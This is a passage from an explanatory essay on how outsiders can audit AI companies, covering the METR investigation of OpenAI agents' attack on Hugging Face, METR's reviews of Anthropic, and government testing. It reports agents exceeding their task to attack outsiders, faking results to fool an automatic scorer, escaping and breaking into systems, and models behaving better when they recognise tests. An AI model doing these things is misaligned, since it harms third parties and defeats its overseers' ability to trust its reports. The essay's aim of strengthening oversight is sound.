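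The strict audit is worth more than the letter because a careless company would often fail it. Six questions help to judge whether a real assessment is like that:

1. Is the examiner independent? People who would lose income or friends by reporting a fault are less likely to report it.
2. How much can the examiner see? A tester who can only send prompts to a model learns nothing about who can copy its weights.
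3. Do the records cover the whole period, and can the examiner check that none are missing?
4. Can the examiner publish an unwelcome finding without the company's permission?
5. Could someone else repeat the work and get the same result?
6. Does anyone face a penalty if the records or statements are false?

A bad answer to the third or fourth question can undermine good answers to the others. For example, an honest expert with excellent access can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chose which week the expert saw.

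### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed outside examination of an AI company's accident so far. Researchers Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

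The researchers read agents' messages and the full records of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that agents usually understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. In about 1,300 records, they found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did. Agents had also worked out how to appear to run one command while running another, and at least 96 records contained results faked this way. The fakes the researchers found were all small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

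Wijk and colleagues almost missed the faked results. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected records and then some 200 more. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and put the traceable share at roughly 30 percent. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 records, chosen by a simple search they could understand and check. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. They learned of the successful fakes only on this last visit.

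Other investigators could copy that sampling test, which lets outsiders measure how complete a company's records are instead of taking its word. The test also shows how misleading a hand-picked selection can be, even when nobody intended to mislead, as seems likely here.

The investigators' independence was good but imperfect. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction choices, but that they stood by their conclusions.

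OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than 100. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether a redaction had removed something important to their conclusions, and they said that none had, except where noted.

Repeating the investigation would be hard because OpenAI holds the records and had shut down and encrypted the main model involved. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and some of the agents in the attack had run on that model. They found that it had described a plainly malicious act too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI attested that the records were unredacted, but the investigators described no penalty for a false attestation.

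### Which dates the investigators could study

Public accounts of the period differ. Richard Blumenthal described a single week, Greg Casar gave the dates as June 26 to July 13, and Wijk and colleagues, in a short summary, gave them as July 7 to 13.

According to their full report, OpenAI set the longer period, but almost all the records the investigators read came from July 7 or later, when the test runs behind the attack began.

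OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software service the agents later used as a message board, and the last date because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the first known escape on May 26 and the July 19 break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The June 27 alert falls within the period, and on-call staff let a test continue after it, but the agreed questions did not cover how employees responded.

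In a letter published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release of the logs. He also noted that the investigators could not study events before and after the period they examined. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and asked whether it had refused any request for data. The investigators had largely answered that question two weeks earlier. On August 3 they proposed a broader set of records and said they could also proceed without it. OpenAI preferred to proceed without it because, it said, the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. It later provided most of what they wanted.

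OpenAI's reply to Casar relied partly on this investigation, which was fair for his questions about the agents' motives. But the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned fixes, and they could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Their work is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it does little to show whether OpenAI runs its tests carefully, which the two legislators most wanted to know.

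The six days at OpenAI were a narrow first look, and METR wants investigations to go further. According to The Decoder, it has called for independent researchers to trace misbehavior back to the training that produced it and to check whether the company's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first look could give the public basic facts sooner.

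METR has also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found gaps in it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the catastrophic risks from its models and asks outsiders to review it. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the case for safety into numbered claims, so reviewers can challenge each one separately, which they could not do with Kwon's letter. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly and consistently working against its developer) is "very unlikely."

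In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

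In that review, METR agrees that risk is low mostly because of what Anthropic's models cannot do. Legislators could easily misread this as praise for Anthropic's care. The reassurance does not extend to the more capable models that Anthropic is trying to build.

The review looks weak by the six criteria. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and made no redactions. Allowing such criticism is modest evidence of openness, since a company with more to hide would be more likely to use its veto. But when companies can veto reviews, the public can't know how many they have blocked.

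In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators saw far more than before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

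Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk METR was assessing. But without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with access to private data is useful here because a company has an interest in finding that its models are still just below a threshold.

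Outside scrutiny can also make a company check its own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth of Claude's break-ins only because it was assembling records for METR, which had not yet examined anything.

### Government testers

Government institutes own no shares in the companies they test and don't need donations from them. A US agency has another advantage over METR, because knowingly lying to the agency about a material fact can be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, whereas lying to an individual senator probably isn't.

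The American and British institutes have been willing to publish unflattering results. In November 2024, they reported on their joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In most cases, the American testers got around the safeguards they tested. In 2025, the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

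But the companies take part voluntarily, and the institutes mostly study models rather than the companies that build them. A test of a model's hacking skill can't show whether managers rushed the launch or whether an engineer could copy the weights. As of September 2026, the White House still had not published its testing framework, so a claim that the government tested a model could refer to a thorough examination or a quick one.

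The British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 the same kind of hacking exercise 43 times. In nine runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Repeated runs were valuable here because a single run would probably have shown nothing wrong. Even 43 runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since nine failures are consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent.

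The institute normally left internet access on during such tests, a practice it has since ended. As a result, its test affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Public testers can be careless too, so someone has to check their work. The institute published an incident report about the test, which is a good sign.

### Turning promises into claims someone can check

Proposals to audit AI companies predate ChatGPT. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many coauthors argued that developers' ethical principles were not enough. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, precise enough for others to test against evidence. They proposed ten ways to support such claims, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of accidents, and logs that let an outsider reconstruct how a company built a system.

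The 2020 paper "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed precisely measuring the computing power used in an AI project. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling superintelligence, and the company and its former employees later disagreed about whether it had kept that promise. If OpenAI had adopted such measurement beforehand, an auditor could have settled the dispute. The company would have needed only to define the total, decide which work counted toward the fifth, and record how much computing power that work used.

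Brundage later left OpenAI and founded an institute devoted to AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, calls for outsiders to check companies' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to private information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would help legislators because companies could no longer call both a brief audit and continuous checking "independent testing" without saying which they meant.

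Kwon answered yes when senators asked about outside testing. A verifiable answer might have been, "Two outside organizations had the final version for at least 20 working days before release, chose their own tests, and could publish without our permission." The two organizations could then confirm or deny each part.

Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out requirements for evaluators, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so its independence needs more explanation than METR's.

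### Standards for guarding model weights

The lack of reported thefts is poor evidence that model weights are safe. A spy who copied a model would keep quiet, and a company with weak monitoring might never notice the theft.

The best-known standard comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

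| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled professionals who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The researchers expected that reaching the highest level would take years and probably require government help. A company could publish the level it aims for without helping thieves. Common commercial security certificates are less informative because they were designed for ordinary business risks, not for a foreign intelligence service trying to steal one particular file.

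An auditor could check specific facts, such as how many people and programs can read the complete weights without someone else's approval. That number would show whether William Saunders's warning about OpenAI's engineers still applies. Better still, the company could place a decoy copy of the weights on its systems and let a skilled team try to steal it, starting with an ordinary employee's access. If a good team with enough time failed, that would be fairly strong evidence that the weights are secure, but weak evidence that they could withstand an attacker with more skill and time.

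Legislators have seen little evidence of this kind. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report contains less than a page on the security of model weights.

### Capture, secrets and false assurance

Critics doubt that a group like METR can hold a company to account. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't throw out its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Accountants follow much stricter rules about personal relationships.

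METR's record contains reasons both to trust and to doubt its reviews. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims and asked for clearer disclosure standards. But in May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes. SE Gyges is right that METR has no power to compel anything, but it is an exaggeration to say that its reviews can't be a meaningful check, because a captured reviewer would not have published that finding.

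If the auditor in the invented example were captured through friendship or money and passed 60 percent of careless companies instead of 30 percent, a pass would raise the senator's estimate only to 60 percent. If the auditor passed every company, a pass would not change the estimate.

Evidence from another industry suggests that audits can be made more reliable. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors routinely reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Legislators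 could apply all three changes to audits of AI companies, although random assignment would be difficult because so few people can currently do the work.

Audits can also expose secrets, because everyone who sees a company's records is another person a spy could target. Auditors have had security problems too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

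Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and taking only their conclusions away, much as the investigators did at OpenAI. They rarely need a copy of the weights. Companies have also shared more with reviewers than with the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts. This let them judge whether the redactions hid anything important without revealing the redacted material to competitors.

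False assurance is the hardest of these problems because it can arise even when everyone is honest. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators worried that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" was premature. A financial auditor can apply settled accounting rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A company's model may score well on a test of good behavior because it learned in training to do well on such tests.

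Two of METR's own assessments support her. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because that would have required harder tasks. In a March review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users, METR (2026) was concerned that models' awareness of being tested weakened the results. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

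Audits are still useful to legislators because auditors can already establish ordinary facts, such as how long a test lasted, whether anyone checked that the sandbox was closed, who approved the launch and who could copy the weights. Most of the questions OpenAI left unanswered in 2026 were about facts like these. It is harder to establish what a model would do in a situation nobody has tested. Cotra wants companies to publish evidence on this so that many researchers can argue over it and the public doesn't have to rely on a few people's private judgment. Until better methods exist, an auditor should state what the examination could not have detected, as METR did with Mythos 5, rather than issue a simple pass.

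### Evidence for the five subjects of the 2024 letter

The senators named five things about OpenAI that the public should be able to trust. The table shows what would count as weak, better and strong evidence for each.

| Subject | Weak evidence | Better evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A description of committees and their powers | A published case in which a committee delayed a profitable launch, with its reasons | An outside examiner reads the minutes over several years and confirms that safety warnings reached people who could stop a launch, and sometimes did |
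| Safety tests | A statement that outside experts tested the model | The testers' names, dates, access and results | Testers choose their own tests, see failed runs, publish without permission, and give others enough detail to repeat the work |
| Treatment of employees | A promise not to retaliate | The actual contract terms, and yearly totals of concerns raised | Legal protection, plus confidential interviews with current and former staff by an outsider who can trace what happened to each warning |
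| Mission and promises | A renewed pledge | A pledge with a number, a date and a definition, and regular progress figures | An auditor measures progress from the company's original records, and the company pays a penalty for false figures |
| Defenses against hackers | No known theft | A stated security level, and a summary of an outside inspection | Skilled teams repeatedly try to steal a decoy copy of the weights, some starting with an employee's access, and a regulator sees every result |
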